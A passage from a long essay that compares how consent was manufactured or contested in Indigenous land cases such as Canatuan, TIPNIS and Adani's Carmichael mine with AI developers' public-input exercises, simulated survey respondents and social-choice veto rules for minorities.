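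Bolivia's ombudsman also found that promising public works around the time of the consultation breached good faith. Amnesty International, which took no position on the road, blamed the dispute largely on the state's failure to consult properly when it should have. Even so, in 2017 the sponsors of a bill to lift the protection cited the consultation as proof that the people had asked for it.

### Four tests

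An outsider could have detected most of these faults without knowing whether the mine or road was a good idea.

| Test | Where it failed | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the representatives? | At Canatuan, the government set up the council that signed | The people chose them by its own rules |
| Who paid for advice? | In TIPNIS, communities had no advisers of their own | The community picked its advisers, whoever paid them |
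| Was "no" on the form? | In TIPNIS, naming a condition counted as a yes | People could refuse outright, and knew what would follow |
| Can an outsider check the record? | At Parsa, an item appeared after the meeting | Participants confirmed the final text, and an observer kept a copy |

The tests examine the process, so failing them does not prove that a people was opposed. The Subanon might still have agreed to some kind of mine if they had decided by their own procedure. But failing the tests means that nobody can use the signature as evidence that they agreed.

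A small community often cannot pay for independent geologists and lawyers unless the company does. Company payment is acceptable if the community hires the advisers and the fee does not depend on the answer. GIZ recommended auditing the costs of each consent process and presenting the accounts to the community.

Checking the record can also conflict with privacy. A people may not want to publish the terms it negotiated or the location of a sacred site, but it could let an independent observer read the agreement and confirm who signed it. That would still provide more information than IFC's critics can get about the agreements IFC says it holds.

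### Testing the developers' studies

The AI schemes asked for opinions, so failing a test for consent is not misconduct. But no community had chosen the participants to represent it, so a developer cannot later claim that a community consented through them.

Survey participants are usually paid, and that alone does not taint their answers. Unlike the cows offered in San Pablo, a fee for an hour's work does not depend on what participants say. Without it, only people with time to spare would take part. A company misleads when it describes paid work as community involvement. Sharvari Bondre, writing for the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, cites data labelling and content moderation as examples. People who do these jobs follow the company's instructions, often for low pay, and paying them does not mean their community has agreed to the product.

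Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study also had no real way to say no. OpenAI had selected the requests, so participants could object to an answer but not say whether ChatGPT should handle the subject at all, or who should set the default. Even when votes are counted honestly, the choice of options can change who is able to block a proposal.

Next, someone has to turn opinions into rules. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the researchers in Anthropic's 2023 experiment did this by hand and produced 75 principles. A language model can now write a whole constitution from people's comments and score each principle for likely support. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared constitutions from two such methods. People had little preference between the two methods' individual principles, but they preferred one method's complete constitutions on every measure. So even a community that had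 approved each principle separately might not approve the whole. The paper also warns developers not to treat the predicted scores as support from stakeholders, who have never seen the principles.

OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, and it acknowledges that it could only find out whether people support a general rule by asking them directly about the rule and its effects on the model. The Philippine agreements that communities saw only after they were signed had the same defect, with far worse consequences. This is the easiest fault for OpenAI to correct, because it could send its draft rules back to the same thousand people.

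OpenAI does best on keeping a public record. It released the participants' answers, so outsiders can compare them with the published Model Spec, but they cannot see the internal review in which OpenAI chose between the proposals. Many other projects are harder to check. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects from public documents, found that the documentation varies widely in quality and that some of it may not last.

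### Simulated respondents

Some researchers now use language models in place of participants. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an AI agent interviews a person about a policy and then deliberates with other agents on that person's behalf. While developing the system, the researchers had the agents interview simulated people, generated by a language model to match the US population by age, gender and occupation. This is a reasonable way to test software, but it would be worthless as public input because no member of the public took part.

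Simulations are also inaccurate. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, the simulated answers differed from real people's by an average of 29 percentage points. On one housing question, 98 per cent of the simulated people chose the same side, compared with 53 per cent of real respondents.

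The simulation was no better at predicting differences between groups. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, with 10 ties. A developer that used such a simulation to learn how a minority differs from the majority would do about as well by guessing. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region gave identical answers to a question 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people. Jang and colleagues found similar problems in all six models they tested.

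In five of the six models, groups of simulated agents ended up in nearly the same place when the agents could not see each other's arguments. The discussion still looked convincing, because the agents replied to each other politely and between 35 and 50 per cent of them changed sides over three rounds. Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a real deliberative poll on nuclear reactors in 2017. These agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. The researchers suggest using simulations to find arguments that people might raise, which does not require the agents to represent anyone.

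Better models may reduce these errors, and *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) recommends checking each simulation against real data for each intended use. But even an accurate prediction that people would consent does not give anyone their permission. A bank that can predict which customers would accept a loan still has to ask them before lending. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls synthetic representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism", and argues that the people represented must be able to correct how a model represents them.

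### Participation-washing

Critics of public involvement in AI call its misuse "participation-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. They say a company asks for people's views after making the main decisions, keeps the views that suit it and then presents the product as the community's choice. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI and journalism, quotes an earlier warning about participation based on "manufactured consent and global power".

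*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) argues that avoiding this would require, among other things, that people be able to refuse the development of a system, which they seldom can. Bondre explains why even sincere organisers leave out the option to refuse. Their funding, careers and deadlines depend on delivering a system, so if participants decided against building it, the project funding the process would end.

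In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich questions whether AI needs this kind of participation. He argues that participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions, and that AI does not create new forms of coercion that would justify these drawbacks. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, which amounts to coercion in a broader sense. That stretches the word, since people cannot easily opt out of electricity either. But Himmelreich's argument does not help a company accused of participation-washing, because if participation is unnecessary, the company has no reason to cite it as a source of legitimacy.

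A better defence is that gathering limited input and describing it openly is research, not a claim to have anyone's consent. OpenAI called its study an early-stage experiment, listed its weaknesses and said that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input. If full consent were required before anyone could run a survey, developers would know less about the people their models affect. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that a country building its own model may end up with a foreign developer's norms by default if it waits for a perfect process. It recommends starting with an imperfect process and marking each provision of the constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that readers can see where people still disagree.

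I think this defence succeeds for the studies themselves, but it depends on what the company says later. OpenAI gave legitimacy as a key goal of its study, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. A survey whose results the company may set aside does not give humanity control. A developer can keep the research defence by claiming less, for example that a thousand people told it their preferences and it decided what to do.

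### Deceit and weak design

The tests leave out motives because outsiders can rarely prove them, but the remedy depends on whether the problem was deceit or weak design. If the commission's findings on Parsa are right, someone meant to deceive, since nobody adds an agenda item after a meeting by accident. The remedy there is to cancel the agreement and punish those responsible. At Canatuan, some officials may have believed that a mixed council was a fair compromise. That belief did not make the agreement any better, but the remedy would have been to start again with representatives the Subanon chose themselves.

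Consent can be manufactured without bad faith. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed 22 documents about three public-sector AI programmes in the United States. Agencies recorded participation as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports, which have no place for a demand that the agency not use the system at all. In Detroit, residents opposed police use of facial recognition, but a fully documented process changed nothing. Pandey and Saxena argue that such records filter out refusal whatever the intentions of the staff who keep them. They chose their cases to show different forms of the problem, so the study does not establish how common it is. A developer could still add a category to its own forms for people who do not want the feature.

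The direction of the errors can suggest intent. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, but in all three villages near Parsa the errors raised the attendance figures, and doubtful answers about the TIPNIS road were counted as yes. OpenAI's study shows no such pattern. The two popular proposals OpenAI did not adopt, on tailored political content and erotica, would have let its models do more and might have made the company money.

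How organisers respond when someone points out a fault can also help show whether consent was manufactured. The Philippine commission went on recognising the Siocon council for four years after the Gukom told it to stop, when it could no longer blame a misunderstanding. OpenAI identified the main gaps in its own study, so if its next study again adopts rules that participants have not seen, the company will have chosen that design knowing its faults.

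## What happens to members who disagree?

Even when a people decides through its own institutions, with full information and no pressure, some members will oppose the decision. In *Evaluating Projects with Affected Indigenous Peoples* (2020), its guidance for banks that follow the Equator Principles, the Equator Principles Association says that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) "does not require unanimity" and "does not confer veto rights on individuals or sub-groups".

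This rule makes sense because requiring unanimity would stop almost every project, including ones the people badly wanted. It would also let a single holdout control a right that belongs to the people collectively, so a rival company could block a project by paying one person.

But the rule sets no minimum majority and doesn't define a sub-group. If a dam would flood one village out of twenty, the villagers could count as a sub-group, which has no veto, or as an affected community, whose consent the company needs. The rule also doesn't cover what a people owes the members who lose. *PS7 Overview* (Baird and Villegas, 2022), a training presentation for the International Finance Corporation, advises companies to expect internal dissent and to allow time for a conclusion that the majority considers legitimate. Testing for legitimacy is sensible, because someone can vote against a mine and still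 accept that the vote was fair, but the majority is the group least likely to complain because it got what it wanted.

A dissenting minority cannot stop a project that its community accepts. Banks have more freedom. If good-faith negotiations end without the community's agreement, a bank may still decide to finance the project after taking advice.

### 294 votes to one

The Wangan and Jagalingou are an Aboriginal people of central Queensland. In 2004 they applied for recognition of their native title, the Australian term for rights in land that come from a people's own laws and customs. Their claim covered about 30,000 square kilometres, including the site where the Indian-owned company Adani wanted to build the Carmichael coal mine. Adani sought an Indigenous land use agreement with them. Once registered, this kind of contract binds everyone who holds native title in the area, whether or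 not they signed it. The agreement would require the Wangan and Jagalingou to permanently surrender native title over up to 2,750 hectares.

A meeting in October 2014 did not approve an agreement with Adani Mining, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018), and the company had to ask again. In June 2015 the claim group chose 12 people to act for it in the native title case, with a representative from each line of descent. Seven of the 12 later signed the agreement over the mine, and five refused.

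The decisive meeting took place on 16 April 2016 in Maryborough. The organisers had advertised it in seven newspapers and written to everyone on a mailing list kept by Queensland South Native Title Services (QSNTS), the statutory body for native title in the region. Under arrangements that Adani approved, a contractor provided buses, hotel rooms and meals, and paid half of each person's allowance in cash on the day. The 341 people who registered included a woman who was not a member of the claim group but said she held native title in the area.

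Those present first resolved that no traditional procedure governed this kind of decision and that they could vote by a show of hands. They then approved the agreement by 294 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. They also resolved that it would bind the people even if some of the 12 refused to sign.

The vote count is a poor measure of how divided the people were, because at least four of the five who refused to sign had chosen not to attend. After the Norwegian reindeer case, the Expert Mechanism warned that a people's participation may later be used to support a decision it opposed. The Carmichael objectors avoided that risk by staying away, but their absence allowed Adani to cite an almost unanimous vote.

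### The challenge over who attended

The five objectors sued, arguing that many of the people in the hall were not Wangan and Jagalingou. Their witnesses said that the meeting was about twice as large as any earlier one, that they had never seen most of those present, and that nobody at the registration desks asked for identification. One witness, Mr C. Dallen, was apparently the Craig Dallen who had signed the agreement. Another described busloads of people arriving from Cherbourg, an Aboriginal town far from the claim area. Coming from Cherbourg proves little by itself, because the Queensland government had forcibly moved Aboriginal families there from across the state, and some of their descendants could well belong to the claim group.

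A witness for the objectors counted 208 people, about 61 per cent of those who attended, with no record of attending an earlier meeting. The judge found errors in the count and said he would not have relied on it. Even if the count had been correct, and all 208 had been ineligible and had voted yes, the result would still have been 86 votes to 1 in favour of the agreement.

The contractor had also asked people who wanted to attend to name their Wangan and Jagalingou ancestor, and used the names of relatives to place callers who did not know it. In unclear cases it asked the relevant member of the 12 whether the caller belonged to their family. The objectors also claimed that some attendees identified with other peoples, but three of the objectors' own witnesses belonged to other claim groups too, including Adrian Burragubba, the best-known opponent of the mine.

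For a few months in 2017, the five objectors had something close to a veto. In a case from Western Australia, the Federal Court held that an agreement of this kind needed the signature of every person named to act for the claim group. That June, Parliament changed the law to validate agreements that only some of the named people had signed. The registrar entered Adani's agreement on the register in December.

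The judge dismissed the objectors' case in August 2018 without deciding who was Wangan and Jagalingou. QSNTS had certified that the organisers had made all reasonable efforts to identify everyone who held or "may hold" native title in the area, and that those people had authorised the agreement. In the judge's view, the law defines this group as broadly as possible because the agreement will bind people who never signed it. He therefore considered evidence about strangers at the meeting irrelevant. His reading protects people whom an organiser might leave out, but not members who fear that newcomers will outvote them.

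In *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2019), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed an appeal. ALHR's *Full Federal Court unable to investigate or remedy potential human rights breaches*, a statement by a group of human rights lawyers, points out that the appeal concerned only whether the certificate and the registration complied with the Native Title Act. Burragubba complained that the ruling would not settle whether the people at the meeting were entitled, under Wangan and Jagalingou law, to give up the land.

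### What became of the objectors

Losing in court was expensive for the objectors. They argued that they should not have to pay the other side's costs because they had sued in the public interest. The Federal Court of Australia disagreed. It repeated what it had said about Burragubba in an earlier case, that he was not seeking money but was advancing the views of one group within the claim group.

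Burragubba owed Adani about $600,000 after his court actions failed, SBS reported in *Traditional Owner bankrupted by Adani continues protest*. He could not pay, and in August 2019 the company had him declared bankrupt. According to SBS, he called this an attempt to silence him. Adani replied that he "refuses to accept the voice of his own people" and promised to give any money it recovered to charity, according to the Nyngan Observer's *Bankrupted man vows to keep fighting Adani*. Also in August 2019, the Queensland government extinguished native title over part of the site.

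Burragubba went on protesting. Opponents set up a ceremonial camp near the mine in 2021, the year it exported its first coal.

Adani was entitled to its costs under the ordinary rule that the loser pays, and the courts had repeatedly rejected the objectors' arguments. Still, the case shows that dissenters can lack both a veto and a way to get a court to rule on who was entitled to vote. One of the objectors went bankrupt trying to get that ruling. An independent check of the attendance list before the vote would have cost far less than the litigation and might have persuaded some of them to attend.

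### Members who have no say

Burragubba could at least have gone to the meeting, but other members may have no part in a decision, often because they are women or young.

The best-known example of women's exclusion is older than the consent standard. In most of Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, land passes through the mother's line. But the Australian company that planned a copper mine there in the 1960s dealt mainly with men, as did the colonial administration. In 1969 women from the village of Rorovana confronted the police and surveyors who came to take land for the mine's port. Conflict over the mine later led to a civil war.

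This pattern isn't universal. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, a political scientist, argued in *Women's Absence, Women's Power* (2013) that Indigenous women in Australia and Canada often played an important part in negotiations with mining companies, although much of the literature described them as excluded. Baird and Villegas tell companies to make sure women and young people take part in the decision. That is good advice, but a company may struggle to follow it if the people's own procedure gives the decision to older men.

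Young people's exclusion is partly deliberate. Only adults could vote at Maryborough, as in almost any election. But voters can replace a government after a few years, whereas a surrender of native title is permanent, so people who were children in 2016 will live with it longest. AI defaults are easier to reverse, but the age gap between the people who set them and the people who use the model may matter more. If a council of elders chooses how a model talks about sex or religion, teenagers may well be the ones who ask about those subjects most often.

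### Minorities within minorities

Political philosophers call people in this position minorities within minorities. A right that protects a small group from the wider society can strengthen the group's leaders against some of its own members.

The standard example is *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), a US Supreme Court case from New Mexico. A 1939 rule of the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people, denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders, but not to the children of men who did. Julia Martinez, whose husband was Navajo, sued on behalf of herself and her daughter. The Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim against the Pueblo, largely because Congress had left such disputes to tribal institutions.

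The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka offered a way to sort such cases in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He supports *external protections*, which shield a group from decisions by the wider society, such as limits on outsiders buying its land. He opposes *internal restrictions*, by which a group limits its own members' basic liberties to suppress dissent. But he thinks outsiders should generally not force a self-governing people to become liberal, any more than they should invade a foreign country to do so. They can criticise it and support members who want reform.

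Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist, argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that this distinction misses too much, because much discrimination against women happens at home, where no official rule restricts anyone. She argued that group rights may harm women unless women, and young women in particular, take a full part in negotiating them. She thought older women often have a stake in the existing order.

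Chandran Kukathas rejects group rights but would still give groups broad freedom. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he treats a cultural community as an association and argues that the state should not interfere in it, even if it is illiberal, as long as members are free to leave. Okin had already responded to this view in 2002, arguing that leaving is often unrealistic for girls, who may have less schooling than their brothers, marry early and grow up unable to imagine another life.

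Suppose a religious community's council asks a developer to stop its model from discussing contraception in the community's language, but a 19-year-old woman in the community wants the information. On Kymlicka's view, this is an internal restriction, and the developer should decline to build it. He could support a rule that stops the model from reciting restricted stories to outsiders, because that would be an external protection. Okin would ask whether any young women had helped write the request. Kukathas could accept the restriction if the woman were free to use another assistant.

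Kukathas's position is more plausible here than it is for marriage or land, because switching to another assistant is much easier than leaving one's family. But the woman can switch only if another assistant works in a language she speaks and nobody is watching her phone. If every developer granted the council's request, she would have no alternative. Okin's question is therefore more useful for a developer to ask before accepting a default, and Kymlicka's distinction gives the developer grounds to refuse some defaults no matter who supports them.

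### What the AI schemes did with disagreement

In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. They used a consensus score so that the larger group could not outvote the smaller. More than half of the 275 statements missed the cut-off. Some were unpopular with both groups, such as the suggestion that an AI should be an ordained minister, but others failed because the groups disagreed.

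Two of the statements rejected for the constitution were direct opposites. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as examples for participants.

Leaving out both statements does not settle the disagreement, although it seems fair because neither group imposed its answer on the other. Users still ask questions that depend on the answer, such as whether a town should be able to quarantine people against their will. The finished constitution also keeps the disagreement in softer words, with one principle that favours "the common good between humans" and another that favours "human autonomy". The model has to resolve it without guidance from either group, and nothing in the text marks the question as disputed.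 Beltoft and colleagues propose labelling contested provisions, which would at least show readers where the public had failed to agree.

OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025 when it acted only on shared preferences, although it acknowledged that disagreements can reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone". This was reasonable, because a company that changes a worldwide default should start with changes most people want.

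The approach is least useful to small communities. If ten of the thousand participants belonged to one people, and all ten objected to an answer that everyone else liked, the company would see 99 per cent agreement. A split among the ten would be even harder to see. In one respect, these objectors are worse off than the Carmichael objectors, who knew what the majority had decided and could argue with it.

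### Would several defaults help?

OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values, and it already lets users personalise its models. This is a good remedy for many disagreements. If a community's default is to begin medical answers with a blessing, a member who dislikes the blessing can turn it off without affecting anyone else. This gives her the freedom to leave that Kukathas describes while letting her keep her place in the community.

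Offering several defaults also creates new problems, because the developer has to decide who gets which one. If the developer assigns defaults by language, the Māori default would reach Māori who reject it, as well as learners with no Māori ancestry. If the developer asks users which community they belong to, their answers create a record that could endanger members of a persecuted faith. The safest arrangement is probably to let people choose a default by what it does, without saying who they are.

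Most people also leave defaults alone. In an online experiment published in 2003, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a state with a new policy on organ donation. 82 per cent remained donors when they had to opt out, but only 42 per cent became donors when they had to opt in. Whoever writes a community's default will shape what many members see, including some who would have chosen differently if asked. Each new default also has dissenters, so a council's default needs the same scrutiny as a company's.

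A setting helps members who disagree only if they are free to change it. A pupil cannot change the settings on a school account, and a wife who shares a phone with her husband may not dare to. A developer could help by keeping changes private and by never letting a community lock a setting for its adult members.

If a community agrees to let a model retell its stories, a storyteller who objects cannot solve the problem by changing her own settings, because she objects to what the model tells outsiders. Weijer and Emanuel's rule that researchers need each participant's consent as well as the community's suggests a partial answer. Under that rule, the storyteller could withhold her own recordings even if the council had approved the project. For stories that belong to the whole community, she would have to accept the decision or try to change it.

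### Can the losing side accept the result?

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate *losers' consent*. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could increase it. They had 181 crowd-workers in the United States vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. The software then told participants that the decision had gone against them, whatever they had chosen.

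The researchers tested two tools. About half the participants first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a visualisation of the other participants before learning the result. It placed each interviewed person on a scale by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Viewers had to open three profiles from across the range of opinion, where they could hear people describe relevant experiences in their own voices. This gave four groups of 42 to 48 people, one of which got neither tool.

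The table gives the visualisation's effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the visualisation | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trusted the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willing to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Felt that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
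| Changed their support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The effects on understanding and trust are large for such a short exercise. People did not come to support the other side's policy, so they seem to have trusted the decision more while still disagreeing with it. The evidence on willingness to abide by the decision is weaker and falls just short of statistical significance.

The interview made people feel more heard, but it also seems to have reduced the benefit of the visualisation. Among people who had been interviewed, the visualisation raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. If they are right, the visualisation would help least with people like Burragubba, who had fought the mine for years.

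The experiment was very different from a community deciding its own affairs, because the participants were paid strangers who did not have to live with the results of the simulated decisions. The comparison also favoured the visualisation, since people who did not see it learned almost nothing about why they had lost. The study could not separate the effect of the recorded voices from that of the chart, and it did not test how people react when they win.

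In follow-up interviews, some participants wanted more than an explanation. One said that being told a majority had supported the policy was no reason at all. Another would honour the decision but expected to be able to protest and write letters.

The most worrying detail is that the researchers selected the profiles in the visualisation in advance so that the crowd's average support always agreed with the decision. Participants saw a crowd that disagreed with them about raising the minimum wage, whichever side they were on. This was a legitimate experimental design, but it means trust rose in response to a majority the researchers had arranged. A developer could produce the same trust with a misleading display, so losers' acceptance is good evidence of a fair decision only if they, or someone they trust, can check the votes behind it.

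## Which voting rules let a minority block a behaviour?

People who lose a vote can check the result only if they know the rule that organisers use to turn individual answers into a decision. These rules differ greatly in how large a minority must be to block a proposal. Social choice theorists, who study such rules mathematically, have begun to apply them to consent. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should accept, given what each member accepts. The society may accept several options or none, and somebody else later chooses among the accepted ones.

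Suppose 100 voters judge ten policies on how a model handles a people's traditional stories. Under one policy, called recital, the model would tell even restricted stories to anyone who asks. Some of the voters belong to that people, and they all reject recital and rank it last. Everyone else approves it. This example uses the definitions in Dong and colleagues' paper but does not appear there.

### Counting approvals

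The simplest rule is a threshold. If *a* of *n* people approve an option, it passes when

a ≥ α × n

where α is the required share. Under a majority threshold, α is one half, so recital passes with 50 approvals. If *s* people object, 100 − s approve, and the objectors block recital only when 100 − s is below 50. They need 51 people.

A higher threshold lets a smaller minority block a behaviour. Kyi and colleagues want a consent assembly to require 75 per cent support, which would let 26 people in 100 block recital. A 90 per cent threshold would let 11 do so. But any 11 people could then block any policy, even if their objections were mild and unrelated to one another, so few policies might pass.

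Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option separately, treat people alike, treat equally liked options alike and never penalise an option for gaining an approval. Judging options separately prevents anyone from changing the result for one option by adding another. But 11 scattered doubts affect a count of approvals in the same way as a serious objection shared by 11 members of a people.

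### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis, the platform behind Anthropic's 2023 experiment, takes some account of who agrees with whom. Its software sorts participants into between two and five opinion groups according to how they voted. For each group, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, estimate the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

P = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted)

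The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted yet. The software then multiplies the groups' estimates to get the group-aware consensus score:

score = P(group 1) × P(group 2) × …

The multiplication lets even one small hostile group keep the score low, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis.

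The protection works only if the software puts the objectors in a group of their own. Suppose 11 of the 100 people object to recital. If they form one group and the other 89 form another, the score is 90/91 × 1/13, or about 0.08. If the software instead makes two groups of 50, with five objectors in one and six in the other, the score is 46/52 × 45/52, or about 0.77. In Anthropic's experiment, Huang and colleagues in effect required a score of 0.723, so the same votes would reject recital with the first grouping and pass it with the second.

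That cut-off gave considerable protection to a minority that the software identified as a group. Even if everyone in the larger of the two groups agreed with a statement, 28 per cent of the smaller group could keep it out by not agreeing. The smaller group made up about a third of the participants, so roughly a tenth of all participants could have blocked a statement. But the cut-off depended on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, so a longer document would have given the same minority less power.

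The grouping is also hard to check. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no single right way to find such groups. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the number of groups in 112 Polis conversations from the final votes and got the reported number in only 70. The software starts each new grouping from the previous one, so an outsider who has only the final votes cannot repeat the calculation.

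*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes an odder problem with multiplying the groups' approval rates. Suppose one group has 70 people, another has 30, and 60 people in total approve a statement. If both groups approve it at the same rate, the score (without the added 1 and 2) is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group approve it but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group did not approve the statement.

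Blair and colleagues propose dividing the participants into approvers and disapprovers of each statement, then averaging over all these divisions. The result depends much less on one grouping, but the method may still do little for a small people. If only one statement in 200 separates its members from everyone else, that division gets only 1/200 of the weight in the average.

### A veto in proportion to size

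In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule that does not require sorting people into groups beforehand. Any set of people who agree strongly enough can together block a share of the options roughly equal to their share of the electorate. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) notes that Moulin's rule always leaves at least one option.

The reason is that the rule in effect gives each person an equal share of the menu to veto. With 100 people, each share is slightly less than one hundredth, so even all of them together cannot block the whole menu. Recital is one of ten policies, so blocking it takes a tenth of the menu. Ten people's combined shares fall just short of that, but 11 people's are enough.

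Dong and colleagues adapt the rule to consent by adding that nobody may help to block an option she approves. They call the result the disapproval veto core. If *m* is the number of options, and *b* is the number that every member of a group of *s* people prefers to the disputed one, the group can block it when all its members reject it and

b/m > 1 − s/n

The minority prefers all nine other policies to recital, so it can block recital if 9/10 > 1 − *s*/100. This requires *s* to be more than 10, so blocking again takes at least 11 people. Eleven people can block recital but cannot also block a second policy, whereas under a 90 per cent threshold they could reject all ten.

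A rule that makes vetoes easier may block every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a version in which a group can veto an option even if its members prefer different alternatives to it. If two people rank three options in opposite orders, each vetoes her last choice, and together they veto the middle one because each prefers her own first choice.

The disapproval veto core avoids this by requiring unity, which real communities often lack. If one of the 11 objectors ranks a different policy last, only eight policies remain that all 11 prefer to recital. Since 0.8 is less than 0.89, the group can't block recital, and the other ten are too few to block it without her. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) offers a guarantee that tolerates some disagreement.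 Each outside option that breaks a group's agreement reduces the group's guaranteed representation by at most one place, and the paper proves that no uniformly smaller reduction is always possible. Its rule ranks all the options, so someone would have to adapt it before using it to decide which options have consent.

The disapproval veto core can also accept an answer that everyone rejects. Suppose four people judge five answers. Each person ranks a different one of the first four answers last and the fifth answer second to last, and rejects both. Each can block her last choice alone, because the share of answers she prefers to it (4/5) is larger than the share of people other than her (3/4). No group can block the fifth answer, so it is the only one that passes, even though three of the four people approve of each of the others. Dong and colleagues describe this fault in Moulin's original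 rule, and their first adaptation does not remove it.

### Weighing objectors against supporters

One remedy is to double everyone's veto budget:

b/m > 1 − 2s/n

Doubling the budgets ensures that no option most people reject can pass. But it also doubles the power of every small group, and six people could now block recital.

Dong and colleagues prefer the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the objectors with the number of people who approve the option, *a*, instead of with the whole electorate. A group whose members all reject the option can block it when

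s/a > 1 − b/m

An option with no approvals fails automatically. For recital, the right-hand side is 1/10. Nine objectors against 91 supporters gives 9/91, or about 0.099, which is slightly too low. Ten against 90 gives 10/90, or about 0.111, which is enough. Ten is only one fewer than the 11 that the disapproval veto core requires, but the advantage over that rule grows with the size of the group. No option passes if more than half the people reject it.

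The approval-weighted rule also prevents extra objectors from helping an option pass. Suppose that 11 of 100 people have blocked recital under the disapproval veto core, and ten newcomers join the vote. The newcomers reject recital too, but they dislike five other policies even more. The original 11 are now exactly a tenth of the 110 voters, which is just too few to block recital, and the newcomers do not share their ranking. Recital passes because more people oppose it. Under the approval-weighted rule, the 11 still face only 89 supporters and still block it. Dong and colleagues found that, with doubled budgets, extra objectors could rescue an option in 31 of 319 real cases. They prove that this can never happen under the approval-weighted rule.

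The disapproval Smith set works differently, by comparing the options in pairs. For options *c* and *d*, the score of *c* against *d* is

(people who approve c and reject d) + (people who reject both but prefer c)

and *c* wins or ties if this is at least as high as the score of *d* against *c*. The set contains every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of such wins or ties. If all 100 people approve some other policy, that policy beats recital even when only one person objects to recital. But if no policy has unanimous approval, a group smaller than half the electorate has no guaranteed veto.

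Dong and colleagues combine the two rules by applying the approval-weighted veto core first, then the disapproval Smith set to whatever is left. This suits a default, because the developer needs only one, and a default that some people reject is hard to justify when everyone accepts another. The combination is less suitable when a community is deciding which of several uses to permit, because the existence of a use that everybody likes does not make a slightly less popular one unacceptable.

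### Whoever writes the menu controls the veto

Suppose the organiser adds ten options that the minority likes even less than recital, such as policies under which the model recites the restricted stories and mocks them. The minority still prefers nine policies to recital, but now out of 20. Under the disapproval veto core, the condition becomes 9/20 > 1 − s/100, so the minority needs 56 people instead of 11 to block recital. Dong and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows directly from their definition.

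| Rule | Condition for blocking recital, ten policies | Smallest minority | Smallest minority after ten worse options are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 100 − s < 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Disapproval veto core | 9/10 > 1 − s/100 | 11 | 56 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | s/(100 − s) > 1/10 | 10 | 36 |
| Doubled veto budgets | 9/10 > 1 − 2s/100 | 6 | 28 |

The added options count as part of the menu even if all 100 people reject them and prefer each of the original ten. With 55 objectors, recital would then pass under the disapproval veto core although most people reject it. The approval-weighted rule limits this effect, because no number of additions can raise its figure above 50. Additions can also help the minority, since ten that it liked better than recital would have cut the 11 to six.

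Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, met this problem while using AI to write statements that a divided public could share. They imagine a language model that writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority the other 1 per cent. Under a veto core, even a very small minority can block the insults because they make up so little of the model's output. If the model wrote insults half the time, blocking them would take more than half the electorate. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the options must itself be broadly acceptable to voters.

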